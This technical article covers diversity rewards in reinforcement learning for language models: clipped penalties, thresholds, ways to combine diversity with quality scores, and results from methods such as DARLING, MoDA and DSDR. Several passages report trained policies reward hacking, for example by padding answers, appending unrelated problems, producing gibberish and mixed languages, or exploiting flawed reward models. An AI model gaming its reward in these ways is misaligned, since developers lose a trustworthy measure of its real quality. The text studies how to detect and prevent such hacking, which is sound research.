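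Padding is harder to spot because each response can look reasonable on its own. The clearest sign is a steady rise in average length over training. If most of the extra diversity disappears when all responses are cut to, say, their first 200 tokens, it probably came from the added text. This test can miss padding at the beginning of a response, so it helps to repeat it with only the last 200 tokens. Truncation is more useful for detecting padding than for calculating the reward. Models did worse when Hu and colleagues calculated the diversity reward from only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens than when they used complete responses.

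Off-topic content can have perfect grammar and a normal length, and it doesn't show up in a chart of final-answer accuracy. A simple test for mathematics is to delete everything after the first final answer and measure diversity again. This would have exposed both the powers of 5 and the problem about Bobby's dog. For open-ended prompts, a person or a language model has to judge each passage. The judge shouldn't ask only whether a passage is related to the prompt, because the problem about the dog might pass.

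Superficial rewording is the hardest to notice, because each response may be a good answer and the fault appears only when someone compares several. It can occur even without a diversity reward. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with plain GRPO, the variety of its four-word sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%, while the number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

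The KL penalty is of most use against the failures at the top of the table, which a reader would probably catch anyway.

### Checking whether the diversity term is to blame

Bad writing in a run with a diversity reward may have another cause. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says no explanation is necessary. The original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with their diversity reward, the model names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of explanation.

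The added reasons are of little use to this user, like the two answers of 53 in the earlier example. The diversity term may have encouraged them, but the reward model for quality may have too, since reward models often give longer answers higher scores. The example doesn't include the model trained with plain GRPO, so we can't tell.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a similar fault under a different kind of reward. Models trained to write stories directly from their own verification scores inserted non-English tokens into the text. In one story printed in the paper, a string of symbols interrupts a sentence about the main character's work. Qwen3-4B's score for repeated n-grams, where higher means more repetition, rose from 11.51 before this training to 13.58 after it. If a penalty on repetition had caused the stray tokens, one might expect the score to have fallen.

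Length rewards can also damage language. If a policy earns more for responses near 1,000 tokens but needs only 400 to solve a problem, it has to add about 600 tokens of filler, and nonsense may earn as much as meaningful text. A strong penalty on long responses can instead lead the policy to drop words and skip steps. Entropy bonuses and high sampling temperatures add unlikely tokens directly.

To measure the diversity term's effect, developers need a control run that replaces the term with a constant and keeps the same model, prompts, length penalty, β and sampling temperature. They can then apply the same five tests to outputs from the same training steps in both runs. If 5% of responses switch language with the diversity term and 4% do so without it, something else causes most of the switching. A gap that small could also be chance, so developers would need several runs of each kind to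 show that the diversity term had any effect.

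## Setting thresholds and clipping the diversity term

In most of the examples so far, the diversity reward keeps rising as a response becomes less similar to its comparison set, so incoherent text gets a higher diversity reward than a sensible new answer. Similarity clipping removes this incentive by making the diversity term constant beyond a threshold. It is unrelated to the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

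### Penalties and bonuses with a limit

Let s be a response's similarity to its comparison set and κ the threshold. The simplest clipped penalty is called a hinge, after its shape:

penalty = λ × max(0, s − κ)

The hinge is zero for similarities up to κ, then rises linearly to λ(1 − κ) for an exact copy. Tan and colleagues use this form in SimPOTrans, with κ set to 0.65.

A developer can also write the term as a bonus for distance d, with a cap c:

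bonus = λ × min(d, c)

The bonus rises in a straight line until the distance reaches c, and from there on it is flat. If d is 1 − s and c is 1 − κ, then

λ × min(1 − s, 1 − κ) = λ(1 − κ) − λ × max(0, s − κ)

The bonus therefore equals a constant minus the hinge penalty. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the constant, so the two versions train the policy in the same way. This equivalence fails if only some responses receive the term. For example, if the program applies it only to responses of acceptable quality, the bonus raises the rewards of those responses, whereas the penalty lowers the rewards of the repetitive ones among them and leaves the rewards of bad responses unchanged.

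A hard step applies the full penalty above the threshold κ and none below it. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* uses a hard step at 0.4. *G-Zero* (2026) builds the step into the similarity measure. Its policy writes questions, and a program merges them into one cluster when their BLEU overlap exceeds 0.5. Each question's penalty is its cluster's share of the batch. In a batch of 64, each of 16 near-copies would receive a penalty of 0.25, while a question alone in its cluster would receive 0.016, however much it differs from the others.

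The sigmoid is a smooth alternative:

sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Its graph is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 at the midpoint x₀ and flattens towards 0 on one side and 1 on the other. A larger k makes the middle steeper. The next table gives the penalties for four responses, with λ = 1, a threshold or midpoint of 0.5, and k = 10.

| Similarity | No clipping | Hinge | Hard step | Sigmoid |
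|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Lowering a response's similarity from 0.4 to 0.05 raises its reward by 0.35 without clipping, by 0.26 with this sigmoid, and not at all with the hinge or the hard step. If the four responses form a group and have equal quality, the unclipped penalty gives the response at 0.05 an advantage of +0.46 and the one at 0.4 an advantage of +0.11, before any division by the standard deviation. The hinge gives both +0.15.

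The response at 0.05 could still be gibberish, and the update would make it more likely. Clipping helps against the word salad from the earlier example, which had a quality of 0.2 and a diversity of 0.9. Without clipping, it outscored a fluent new answer (0.8 for both) once λ exceeded 6. With κ at 0.5, neither response is penalized, so the new answer scores higher at any λ. The word salad still outscores a fluent repeat (quality 0.8, diversity 0.1) once λ exceeds 1.5. That limit was 0.75 without clipping, but it rose only because the clipped penalty has a smaller scale, with a maximum of 0.5. Dividing the penalty by 1 − κ restores the old maximum of 1 and brings the limit back to 0.75.

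A clipped diversity term therefore still needs a separate quality check, such as the threshold in *Forty Shades of Blue*. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) applies the same one-sided approach to an evaluation score, which falls when outputs become more repetitive but doesn't rise when they become less repetitive. The paper warns that this doesn't ensure fluency or rule out all reward hacking.

### Side effects of a threshold

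When every response in a group has a similarity below κ, all the penalties are zero and the diversity term doesn't affect the update, as intended. But the sampling noise that favoured navy over azure still does, so similarities can gradually rise until some responses pass κ and the penalty counteracts the rise. A threshold can therefore keep variety from falling below a minimum but can't raise it above that minimum.

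A hard step also gives the same penalty to every response above the threshold. At κ = 0.5, four responses with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 all receive the full penalty, so a policy that has already collapsed isn't rewarded for partial progress. The hinge penalizes them by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which favours the least repetitive of the four.

Outputs also tend to settle just inside the threshold. Suppose the innkeeper's best reply is one he has already given, and quality falls by 0.3 as the reply moves from an exact copy (s = 1) to something completely different (s = 0):

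reward = 1 − 0.3 × (1 − s) − diversity penalty

With λ at 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Similarity to the earlier reply | Reward without clipping | Reward with a hinge at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The hinge moves the highest total reward from a similarity of 0, where the loss in quality is greatest, to exactly 0.5, because any further change lowers quality without increasing the diversity reward. This holds for any λ above 0.3, so κ determines the final similarity, and λ only has to be large enough for the policy to reach it. A developer should therefore set κ to a similarity that would be acceptable in most outputs. A value chosen as a generous limit for rare bad cases will probably become typical. Training will also favor whichever change reaches κ with the least loss of quality, which may be replacing a few words if the measure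 is lexical.

Thresholds also don't transfer reliably between embedding models. Suppose a second model gives all texts a large shared component, so that its cosine similarity is 0.7 + 0.3 × the first model's. The four similarities in the first table become 0.97, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.715. With κ still at 0.5, all four responses receive a penalty, and the strangest one again receives the smallest. The equivalent threshold for the second model is 0.85. Real embedding models differ in less regular ways, so a formula can't convert κ reliably.

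Text length has a similar effect on lexical measures. If two sentences have 15 distinct bigrams each and share a phrase containing ten of them, their Jaccard similarity is 10/20, or 0.5. If two passages of 100 distinct bigrams each share the same phrase and nothing else, their similarity is 10/190, or about 0.05. A threshold of 0.4 would catch the copied phrase in the sentences but miss it in the passages. Comparing sentence by sentence reduces this problem, but κ then applies to sentence similarity and reveals little about whole responses.

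### A midpoint that moves with the batch

The right threshold also depends on the size of the comparison set, because the highest similarity to twenty earlier texts is usually greater than the highest similarity to two. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in their paper on safety testing at OpenAI, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy writes a series of test prompts with the same goal, and each prompt after the first earns a diversity reward for differing from the earlier ones.

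The program first removes from each embedding the directions that represent the goals, so that the comparison concentrates on style and tactics. The raw diversity r is 1 minus the highest similarity to any earlier prompt in the series. The program then normalises r over the batch and applies a sigmoid:

z = (r − batch mean) ÷ (batch standard deviation + 0.1)

diversity reward = sigmoid(z), with k = 5 and x₀ = 0

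A prompt with average diversity for its batch gets a reward of 0.5. The reward is 0.007 at a z of −1, 0.92 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 1, so diversity beyond a z of 1 adds almost nothing to the reward. If the four responses from the first table were a whole batch, their rewards would be about 0.01, 0.10, 0.79 and 1.00. Lowering the similarity from 0.4 to 0.05 would still add 0.2 in this small batch, because the sigmoid has not yet flattened out at 0.4.

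This design provides a signal unless all prompts in a batch are equally diverse, since otherwise some are below average. The average prompt earns 0.5 whether the batch contains near-copies or completely different prompts, so the reward doesn't measure how varied the batch is. During training, the program sends the policy a message that a prompt was too similar to past successes if its diversity reward is below 0.5. The policy can therefore receive this message for a prompt that a human reader would call new, if the rest of the batch is newer still.

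The 0.1 in the denominator keeps tiny differences from mattering too much. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.2, a prompt one standard deviation above the mean has a z of 0.67 and gets 0.97. If the standard deviation is 0.01, such a prompt has a z of 0.09 and gets 0.61. Without the 0.1, both would get 0.99.

Beutel and colleagues use a second sigmoid, with a midpoint of 0.75 and a k of 10, to keep the first prompt in each series close to an example that matches the goal. They apply it to cosine similarities from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, so the fixed midpoint would need adjusting for any other embedding model. This reward applies only to the first prompt and the diversity reward only to later ones, so no prompt has to satisfy both. To check the quality of later prompts, they multiply the diversity reward by an effectiveness score and a length factor. They added the length factor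 because the policy could easily increase diversity by attaching arbitrary text, which limiting the diversity reward doesn't prevent.

### How normalisation can undo a bound

A bound on the reward doesn't necessarily bound its effect on training. Suppose four responses have equal quality and penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01. The mean penalty is 0.0025, and the standard deviation is 0.0043. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are

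+0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73

If the last penalty is 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both a hundred times larger, so the advantages are the same. In practice they differ slightly, because implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. A response barely over the threshold is therefore discouraged nearly as strongly as an exact copy would be. Lowering λ or κ doesn't help, because it only changes the size of the penalty.

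The effect is strongest when quality scores are equal, which is common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. If quality varies within the group, those differences account for most of the standard deviation, and a penalty of 0.01 stays small. Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, preserves the bound in every case. A larger constant in the denominator preserves part of it. With a constant of 0.1, as in the OpenAI sigmoid, a penalty of 0.01 produces an advantage of −0.07, and a penalty of 1 produces −1.41.

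### Testing the cap on an image generator

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, tested different caps, although they trained image generators rather than language models. They used GRPO to make two versions of Stable Diffusion produce images that people would prefer, as predicted by a reward model. An image's diversity is the average squared distance between its embedding and those of the other images in its group. The program clips this value:

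diversity reward = min(max(diversity, 0), σ)

Here σ is the cap, which Liu and colleagues set to 1 in their main experiments. If the embeddings have length 1, a squared distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. Before training, images of the same prompt had an average squared distance of 0.75 in one model and 0.65 in the other, so the cap mostly affects images that are unusually different from the rest. They clip because noisy or low-quality images lie far from normal ones and can have exaggerated diversity scores. The same reasoning applies to text.

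When the cap was too small, most images reached it early in training, the diversity reward could no longer distinguish them, and diversity then fell quickly. Later in training, the diversity advantages became noisier and the preference score improved more slowly. A cap of 1 gave more stable training than a cap of 2, which let more outliers through. The choice of cap affected stability more than the final result.

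Normalisation causes this noise. The program computes separate advantages for preference and diversity, divides each by its own standard deviation, and then adds them. Suppose the cap is 0.3 and, in a group of eight images, seven reach it and one scores 0.29. The seven each get a diversity advantage of +0.38 and the other gets −2.65, the same as if it had scored zero. Because the two rewards have separate standard deviations, variation in the preference score can't reduce this effect.

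The study also tested the diversity reward alone, which improved embedding diversity by 50% and the preference score by 55%. The tested version included the cap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

Comparable ablations of the threshold in a diversity reward are hard to find for language models. Tan and colleagues switched their penalty on and off but didn't compare the threshold of 0.65 with other values. Beutel and colleagues removed whole components of their reward but didn't vary the sigmoid, though they report that their method is sensitive to reward shaping and that results vary a lot between runs. Hu and colleagues cap their diversity reward as the image study does, and give it only to correct answers.

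*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) grouped trained models' solutions to mathematics problems by the similarity of their text and got the same results with several similarity thresholds. This is only weak evidence that the choice of threshold matters little during training, because a policy adapts to the threshold it is trained with, whereas the solutions in this analysis were already fixed.

### Choosing κ from acceptable texts

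Without such evidence, a developer can set κ by measuring how similar good but different answers usually are. The following procedure is an untested suggestion.

1. Take a sample of training prompts and collect at least two acceptable answers to each, preferably written by people.
2. Ask readers to mark each pair of answers as different or as a repeat. Add paraphrases if there are too few repeats.
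3. Compute the similarities exactly as the reward will, with the same embedding model, text lengths and preprocessing.
4. Set κ at a high percentile of the different pairs, such as the 95th, so that the penalty rarely affects an acceptable difference.
5. Check what share of the repeats lies above κ. If many lie below it, choose another similarity measure, since no threshold can separate the two kinds of pair.
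6. During training, have readers compare outputs whose similarity is just below κ. If these look like repeats, the policy has found a cheap way under the threshold.

The sample should be fairly large, because with 200 different pairs, only ten lie above the 95th percentile, and the true share above κ could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Prompts also differ in how much their answers can vary. Four correct explanations of how a vaccine works will resemble one another more than four short stories will, so a single κ would be too strict for the explanations or too lenient for the stories.

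If the reward uses the highest similarity to a larger set, a threshold based on single pairs will give too many false alarms, because each extra comparison adds another chance of one. The developer should instead build comparison sets of the same size as in training and take the percentile of their highest similarities. If the reward averages over a group, the developer should take the percentile of group averages.

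If human answers aren't available, the developer can use samples from the reference model after readers remove the bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) is the nearest published precedent, though it rewards similarity to a reference text instead of diversity. For a similarity score s, its reward is zero up to a threshold τ and (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ) above it. The threshold corresponds to the level the model reached after its initial fine-tuning.

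Calibrating on a model's outputs carries over any lack of diversity the model already has. In the study by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, for example, the original Llama model's stories were much more alike than human-written ones, so a κ based on the model's stories would allow its usual degree of repetition.

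## Combining diversity with quality

Clipping limits how much reward an output can get for being strange, but the training program still has to combine the diversity term with a quality score. It can add or multiply the two. It can apply a quality gate, which gives the diversity reward only to outputs whose quality reaches a threshold. It can take the minimum of the two scores, as KuaiRP's role-playing reward does. Or it can treat quality as a constraint, so that the policy has to maintain a set level of quality while it maximises diversity.

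The table applies the first four rules to four invented answers. The sum gives both scores equal weight. The gate adds the diversity score to the quality score if quality is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the reward is the quality score alone.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product | Gate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Different good answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
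| Different mediocre answer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every rule ranks the different good answer first. The sum ranks gibberish above the common good answer, and so does the product, though narrowly (0.095 against 0.09). The two tie under the minimum. These three rules also rank the mediocre answer above the common good one. That may be right for brainstorming, where a tenth copy of the same idea adds little, but it is wrong for most other uses. If the four answers formed a group, the common good answer would have an advantage of +0.28 under the gate and a negative advantage under the other three rules, before any division by the standard deviation.

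However, the gate makes the reward jump at the quality threshold. An answer with a diversity of 0.7 receives a reward of 0.49 if its quality score is 0.49, but 1.2 if its quality score is 0.50. If the quality score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mediocre answer passes the gate about 16% of the time and receives an average diversity reward of 0.11. The gibberish almost never passes because it is four standard deviations below the threshold.

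The minimum and the product give the same reward when every score is 0 or 1, as in KuaiRP. With graded scores, the minimum depends only on the lower one, so the common good answer would still earn 0.1 if its quality dropped from 0.9 to 0.2.

### Why DARLING multiplies

Li and colleagues multiply the quality score by their classifier's diversity term rather than add the two, because a difference in scale can distort a sum. If every quality score were ten times as large, every product would be too, and the ranking would not change.

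When quality is multiplied by diversity, the ranking of responses depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Training a reward model on human preferences doesn't determine that zero, because it determines only the differences between scores. Adding 1 to every score changes none of the model's predictions about which response people would prefer, but it does change the products.

| Answer | Original product | 1 added to quality | 0.5 subtracted from quality |
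|---|---|---|---|
| Common good answer | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Different good answer | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| Different mediocre answer | 0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 |
| Gibberish | 0.095 | 1.05 | −0.38 |

Adding 1 to every quality score makes gibberish score almost as high as the different good answer. Subtracting 0.5 instead makes the product rank the answers in the same order as the gate. A developer who multiplies quality by diversity should therefore set zero at the lowest acceptable quality. However, the product then favours repetition among bad answers, because gibberish with a diversity of 0.1 would score −0.04 instead of −0.38. In a sum, unlike in a product, adding a constant to every quality score has no effect, since GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but changing the scale of the scores alters the balance between quality and diversity.

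Li and colleagues also tested adding the two scores after normalising each one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first three columns give win rates in per cent, and the hard prompts are difficult mathematics and programming tasks.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard, creative writing | ArenaHard, hard prompts | Distinct answers per prompt |
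|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without division by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 68.1 | not reported | 2.28 |
| Normalised quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

The normalised sum did nearly as well as the product. It was two points behind on AlpacaEval and slightly ahead on both parts of ArenaHard, where the margins of error are about three points. The product's main advantage is therefore convenience, because it needs no normalisation and has no weight to tune.

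DARLING omits the division by the standard deviation, while the GRPO run in the first row keeps it. Omitting the division from plain GRPO (second row) gains 3.8 of the 6.4 points separating GRPO from DARLING on AlpacaEval, and 7.0 of the 7.7 points on creative writing. Most of the improvement in quality therefore came from omitting the division, which has nothing to do with diversity. The increase in variety came from the diversity term, since plain GRPO produced only 2.28 distinct answers even without the division.

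### DARLING's results in writing and mathematics

The largest gains in writing were on EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares responses to 32 creative writing prompts. The comparisons yield an Elo rating, as in chess.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 636 | 659 | 905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 737 | 1,261 | 1,531 |

Relative to models with similar ratings, the smaller model did best on originality and avoiding clichés. Li and colleagues don't report an EQ-Bench rating for GRPO without the division, so part of the gain may again come from removing it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING also raised the AlpacaEval win rate from GRPO's 73.3% to 80.4% and the number of distinct answers from 2.31 to 4.26.

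Li and colleagues sampled from the trained models at five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. DARLING offered a better combination of quality and variety than GRPO at both model sizes, and raising the sampling temperature didn't make GRPO match it.

The mathematics results are easier to interpret, because omitting the division hardly changed GRPO's scores there. For Qwen3-14B-Base, average accuracy on a single attempt over four sets of competition problems rose from 32.2% with GRPO to 36.1% with DARLING. (These averages come from the detailed results. The main text gives a gain of only 1.9 points.) The share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 60.0% to 70.2%. The biggest improvement was on HMMT 2025, from 34.4% to 50.4%, or about five more of its 30 problems.

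When the quality score is an answer check, wrong answers earn nothing, and multiplying the score by diversity shifts training effort towards hard problems, which may explain part of the gain. Suppose all correct solutions in a group of eight use the same method and the classifier labels every wrong one as different from them. On a hard problem with two correct responses, each correct response has a diversity of 6/7. On an easy problem with six, each has a diversity of only 2/7. Plain GRPO would give a correct response an advantage of 0.75 on the hard problem and 0.25 on the easy one, a ratio of three to one. With the product, the advantages are 0.64 and 0.07, a ratio of nine to one, even though the correct solutions all use the same method in both groups.

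### A quality gate for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a method called MoDA (Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment), which sets a different gate for every prompt. Before training, the initial policy writes five reference responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The threshold is

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

With reference scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α at 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. This kind of gate allows for hard prompts, on which even good responses score low. But with only five references, a single unusual one can shift the threshold a lot. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 give a threshold of 5.2, which four of the five references would fail. Scores of 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8 give a threshold of 2.6, so responses much worse than usual would pass.

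The policy then writes six responses to each prompt. A response that passes the gate receives a diversity reward equal to half its cosine distance from the most similar of the other five. Every response also receives a quality reward, which is positive above the threshold and negative below it, and levels off in both directions. The program then subtracts the penalties for length (above 512 tokens), language and formatting.

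The diversity reward has a weight of 100 and the quality reward a weight of 1. If the quality reward ranges from −1 to 1, a response that barely passes the quality threshold earns a higher total reward than the best possible response if its similarity to its nearest neighbour is more than 0.02 lower. Training therefore rewards responses above the threshold almost entirely for diversity.

MoDA also gives each of the six responses a numbered role by putting a different instruction in front of the prompt, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The researchers chose numbers over written personas to avoid imposing their own ideas of which perspectives would be useful. After training, users can include the role instructions to get several answers or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

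The researchers compared MoDA with the original Qwen3-8B and with DivPO (Diverse Preference Optimization), which uses pairs of responses to train a model to favour rare good responses over common bad ones. The next table covers models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. In HypoBench, models propose hypotheses that could explain a dataset, and in PreScience, they write the title and abstract of a possible future paper. Diversity is the mean cosine distance between responses to the same prompt, and each test has its own scale for quality.

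| Test | Qwen3-8B: diversity, quality | DivPO: diversity, quality | MoDA: diversity, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.224, 4.58 | 0.380, 4.87 | 0.470, 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.144, 4.03 | 0.198, 3.89 | 0.547, 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.155, 4.25 | 0.233, 3.96 | 0.176, 3.96 |

MoDA improved both quality and diversity on NoveltyBench. On HypoBench it gained a lot of diversity with a small loss of quality, and on PreScience it lost quality and gained almost no diversity. DARLING, trained on the same data, reached a diversity of 0.541 on PreScience, but its quality fell to 2.33. Multiplying the quality and diversity rewards allows this trade, which gating diversity on quality should prevent.

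MoDA raised diversity from 0.132 to 0.482 on a fourth test, a set of open-ended questions called Infinite-Chat, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports a quality score, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. That score is the average accuracy on seven general tests, which the model answered without a role, so it doesn't measure the quality of the Infinite-Chat responses. Nearly all of the rise came from three multiple-choice tests, with the largest gain on TruthfulQA (22.2% to 57.9%). The original model scores 64.9% on TruthfulQA when it reasons before answering, so MoDA may have changed the model's approach to such questions more than its knowledge.

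The version of MoDA that reasons before answering shows that responses can become too diverse. On NoveltyBench, its diversity rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On Infinite-Chat, its diversity reached 0.909, meaning that two responses to the same question had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09.

### What the gate and the roles contribute

The researchers trained several variants of MoDA to separate the effects of its parts. The table shows average accuracy on the seven general tests, with and without the role instructions, and diversity on Infinite-Chat.

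| Variant | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, no training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
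| MoDA with a single role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| MoDA with written personas | 70.1% | 66.1% | 0.194 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

At a diversity weight of 100, the sum reduced accuracy with roles to 5.4%, while MoDA, which uses the same weight but adds a gate, kept it at 71.6%. A sum with a weight of 1 was also safe and moderately increased diversity, but the policy collapsed at some weight between 1 and 10. Without a gate, a developer would have to find that limit by trial and error.

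The numbered roles contribute much less. With the same "You are role 1" instruction for all six responses, diversity was 0.239, compared with 0.257 for six different roles. Without training, the role instructions raised the original model's diversity only from 0.132 to 0.145. Accuracy was 1.7 points higher with six roles than with one when the prompts included roles, and 4.2 points higher when they didn't. The second comparison may not be fair. The variants trained for two passes through the data, but the 73.2% for MoDA is identical to the figure for the main model, which trained for four.

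Answers that resemble each other or fit the question poorly can still pass the gate. When asked to name one well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, Qwen3-8B answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles gave six different answers: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. Four of these titles contain "night" or "midnight", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, does not often appear in such lists.

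### Quality as a constraint

A gate judges each output separately, while a constraint usually applies to the average over all outputs, which can make a large difference. Suppose a policy must maximise average diversity while keeping average quality at 0.5 or higher, and can choose only among the four answers in the first table. Its best strategy is to write the different good answer 57% of the time and gibberish the other 43%. This gives an average quality of 0.5 and an average diversity of 0.75, compared with a diversity of 0.6 if it always wrote the different good answer.

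Training programs commonly enforce a constraint with an adjustable weight μ:

reward = diversity + μ × (quality − 0.5)

The program raises μ while average quality is too low and lowers it while quality is higher than required. In this example μ settles at 0.5, where the different good answer and the gibberish both earn 0.75. The developer doesn't have to choose a fixed weight, and training doesn't keep pushing quality beyond the required level at the expense of diversity. But the policy can still produce gibberish as long as its other outputs keep average quality high enough.

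A separate constraint on gibberish removes most of this loophole. In DiveR-CT, the red-teaming method by Zhao and colleagues, a classifier scores each test prompt for gibberish, and the policy has to keep that score within a limit while keeping its prompts effective. If the classifier were perfect, giving gibberish a score of 1 and everything else 0, a limit of 0.05 on the average score would allow at most 5% gibberish, however good the other outputs were.

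### Paying only for correct answers

When a program can check answers, the simplest gate is correctness. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, give a diversity bonus only to correct solutions of mathematics problems:

reward = correctness + 0.001 × min(diversity, cap)

for correct solutions, and zero for wrong ones. Diversity is the average of two measures. One is half the mean cosine distance to the other responses in the group, and the other is the share of unique formulas, which Hu and colleagues also used.

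A bonus of at most 0.001 has little effect in a group that contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer is correct, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the bonus, just as it magnifies a tiny similarity penalty. The bonus therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker in groups that would otherwise provide no training signal.

The second part of DSDR encourages randomness in the choice of tokens, but only within correct solutions and most strongly in the most unusual ones. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

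| Model | GRPO | DAPO | DSDR | DSDR without the diversity bonus | DSDR without the randomness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7% | 32.1% | 36.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.6% | 40.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% | 41.2% |

Removing the diversity bonus lowered the smaller model's score by 5.4 points and the larger one's by 3.0. Wan and colleagues found that larger bonuses made the results more variable without consistently improving them. They didn't train a version that also gives the bonus to wrong answers, so their study doesn't show how much restricting it to correct answers contributes. The best evidence on that is still the comparison by Hu and colleagues, in which accuracy fell unless only correct responses received the diversity reward.

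Even when only correct answers earn the bonus, a policy can increase it with text that the correctness check ignores. DQO's policy did this with unrelated problems, and the policy that Li and colleagues trained with four-word sequences did it with remarks about the task. In one of their examples, headings such as "What I Learned" and "Score Prediction" follow the final answer.

### When the quality score is wrong

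All of these rules rely on the quality score. If the reward model mistakenly gave the gibberish in the first table a quality score of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the gibberish would receive 1.55 under the sum and the gate and 0.57 under the product, in each case more than the different good answer receives. Under the minimum, the two would tie. A diversity term probably makes such mistakes more likely to affect training, because it rewards unusual text, and a reward model tends to be least reliable on text unlike the examples it learned from.

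MoDA ran into this problem in two ways, and the gate alone prevented neither. Its reward model gives long responses higher scores even when a short one would do. Another model trained with MoDA, GLM-4-9B, began adding needless introductions such as "As a model...", and its quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting the introductions raised the score only to 3.3. GLM-4-9B also mixed languages so heavily that MoDA had to raise the weight of the language penalty from 0.1 to either 10 or 100 (the paper gives both figures).

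Training on a reward model's score can also reduce quality when the reward has no diversity term. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks, creative writing and replies to patients in counselling. In each task, the reward came from a model trained on people's preferences, and a separate benchmark measured quality. The reward rose throughout training, but the benchmark score for writing peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8, and the score for counselling fell from 3.69 to 3.37.

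The outputs also became repetitive. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay". A diversity term that compares embeddings of whole responses might have discouraged the space stories, but it probably wouldn't have discouraged the "Okay" openings, since one word barely changes the embedding of a long reply.

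Better training data for the reward model didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues collected about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies, each with a good reply and one showing the faults they had found, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the faults were new. Training on multi-turn conversations, in which the reward model was given the policy's earlier replies, also led to a decline.

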